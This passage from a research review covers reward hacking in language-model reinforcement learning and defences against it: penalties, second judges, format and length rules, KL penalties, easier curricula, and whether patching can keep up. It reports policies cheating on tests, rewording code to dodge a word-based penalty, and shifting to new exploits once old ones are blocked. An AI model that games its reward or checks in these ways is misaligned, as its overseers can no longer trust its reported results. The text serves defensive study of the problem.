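By the end of ordinary training with a 14B policy, 95.9% of the solutions that passed involved cheating, compared with 4.0% when training included the penalty. In the 8B experiments, the share of attempts that were honest and also passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17% with the penalty. But when the penalty depended on word frequencies, the policy changed its wording and continued to cheat.

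Some developers already use such checks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second judge that reads code that has passed its tests and gives zero reward if it finds a successful hack. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a language model to partly judge an agent's work, and adds rules that penalize tricks such as running the same test command repeatedly to look diligent. These rules can only subtract reward, so the policy can't earn any by gaming them. Neither report measures separately how much its check contributed.

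### Constraining the reward and the policy

#### Format and length rules

The cheapest defences are rules that a program applies alongside the judge's score. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and a program gives every empty response a 0, whatever the judge would have thought of it. The same work discourages padding with

penalty = −½ × min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G),

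where L is the number of words in the response and G the number in the reference answer. If the reference has 10 words, a response of up to 20 words loses nothing, one of 30 words loses 0.25, and anything from 40 words up loses 0.5.

*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, warns that a penalty for short outputs can leave an empty page with a higher reward than half a page of text. The model's reward instead multiplies the content scores by a factor that shrinks when the output is too short. An empty page has no content score, so it gains nothing.

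Strict rules can also help when training an agent. In *Maco-RL* (2026), the reward repeatedly collapsed on one set of tasks, partly because a language model graded leniently. The developers tightened the checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that made a malformed tool call, giving it zero reward. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

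A policy can learn to satisfy a format rule without learning to answer correctly. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* reports a run that rewarded only format. Correct formatting rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. This case is extreme because correct answers earned no reward, but a format bonus carries the same risk on questions the policy can't solve.

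Penalizing one bad behavior can push a policy into another. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies answers based on supplied passages, where a policy can score well by copying sentences. A penalty just large enough to remove copying's advantage over original writing already led to refusals, and a larger one would have pushed the policy further from the passages.

#### Several judges

Requiring two judges to both accept an answer lowers the false positive rate, but it also rejects more correct answers. If each judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept lowers these rates to 1% and 81%.

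In practice, errors are correlated across verdicts. When Kong and colleagues required eight verdicts from their proof judge to agree, the percentage of flawed proofs it accepted fell only from 23.0% to 15.0%. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to almost nothing. Different judges should share fewer errors than repeated verdicts from one judge, but they still share some. Moya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

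#### KL penalties and early stopping

Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty failed to prevent hacking at any of the four strengths they tried, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* gives a mathematical reason. If training ran until nothing more could be gained, the probability of each response would be proportional to

its starting probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the penalty's coefficient. The formula contains the reward but not whether the response deserved it.

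A KL penalty can favour correct answers over an exploit only where they were much more common than the exploit to begin with. On a question where ordinary attempts earn 0, an exploit that earns 1 might start out in one in a million responses. With the penalty's coefficient β at 0.04, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion, and the policy ends up writing almost nothing else. A β of about 0.11 would hold the exploit to 1% of responses, but it would also hold a correct answer that started at one in a million to 1%.

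Early stopping has a similar limit. It can only keep what the policy learned before the exploit spread. Even the best checkpoint from Huang and colleagues' hacked run on DeepScaleR was barely better than a policy trained with the matching rule.

#### Choosing easier questions

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest another precaution, training on easier questions, though nobody has tested it as a remedy. They trained the same policies on hard questions, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easier ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploits spread in 7 of 12 runs on the hard questions and in none of the 12 on the easier ones.

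GRPO's formula explains much of the difference. When a judge accepts about a fifth of the responses to a question, an accepted exploit has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. When it accepts about two-thirds, the advantage is only 0.7 to 0.8. A developer could begin with questions that the policy usually solves and add harder ones as it improves, though this would slow progress on the questions where the policy has the most left to learn. The two sets of questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

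### Whether patching can keep up

All of these remedies leave the judge imperfect, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Pessimists argue that a policy can write an enormous number of responses, while a developer can only patch flaws that somebody has found. Each patch reduces the reward from one exploit and doesn't affect the others. More capable policies and longer training runs also make the search for new flaws more effective, without making people any better at writing patches. Two results are consistent with this argument. When Lyu and colleagues blocked exploits, replacements took over within 20 steps of when the originals would have, and a policy in *hacktrace* got around a penalty by rewording its code.

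The defence could be automated too, by training the judge against the policy so that both improve together. The judge could keep an archive of every exploit found so far, so the policy would have to find new ones. But the policy can get unlimited verdicts from the judge, while the judge can learn what is actually correct only from labels that someone has to supply. Moya and colleagues' proof supports this last point.

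On the optimistic view, a judge doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it rewards honest work more than any exploit the policy is likely to find. Li and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this. When they ran their search again on the hardened Qwen3-30B, none of the 807 candidate strings worked, and the policy had little more success finding exploits during training. The drop in accepted empty responses also suggests that one repair can block more than one exploit. If so, the number of possible exploits matters less than the number of different weaknesses behind them.

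The two sets of experiments are hard to compare. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule and left the judge unchanged, using policies that had been taught many other exploits. Li and colleagues changed the judge itself, but tested it against a 0.5B policy for 500 steps. A more decisive experiment would repair a judge, train a strong policy against it until the policy found a new exploit, and repeat this for many rounds. If each repair lasted longer than the one before, the repairs would be making the judge harder to exploit.

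Such an experiment would also have to track the correct answers that the judge rejects. A judge trained to catch a policy cheating has an incentive to find fault with everything, and the policy might respond by writing defensively or stop learning. One proposal is to let the policy appeal a rejection by supplying evidence that a separate judge can check. Appeals would recover some of the rewards lost to wrong rejections, but they would also give the policy a second judge to persuade.
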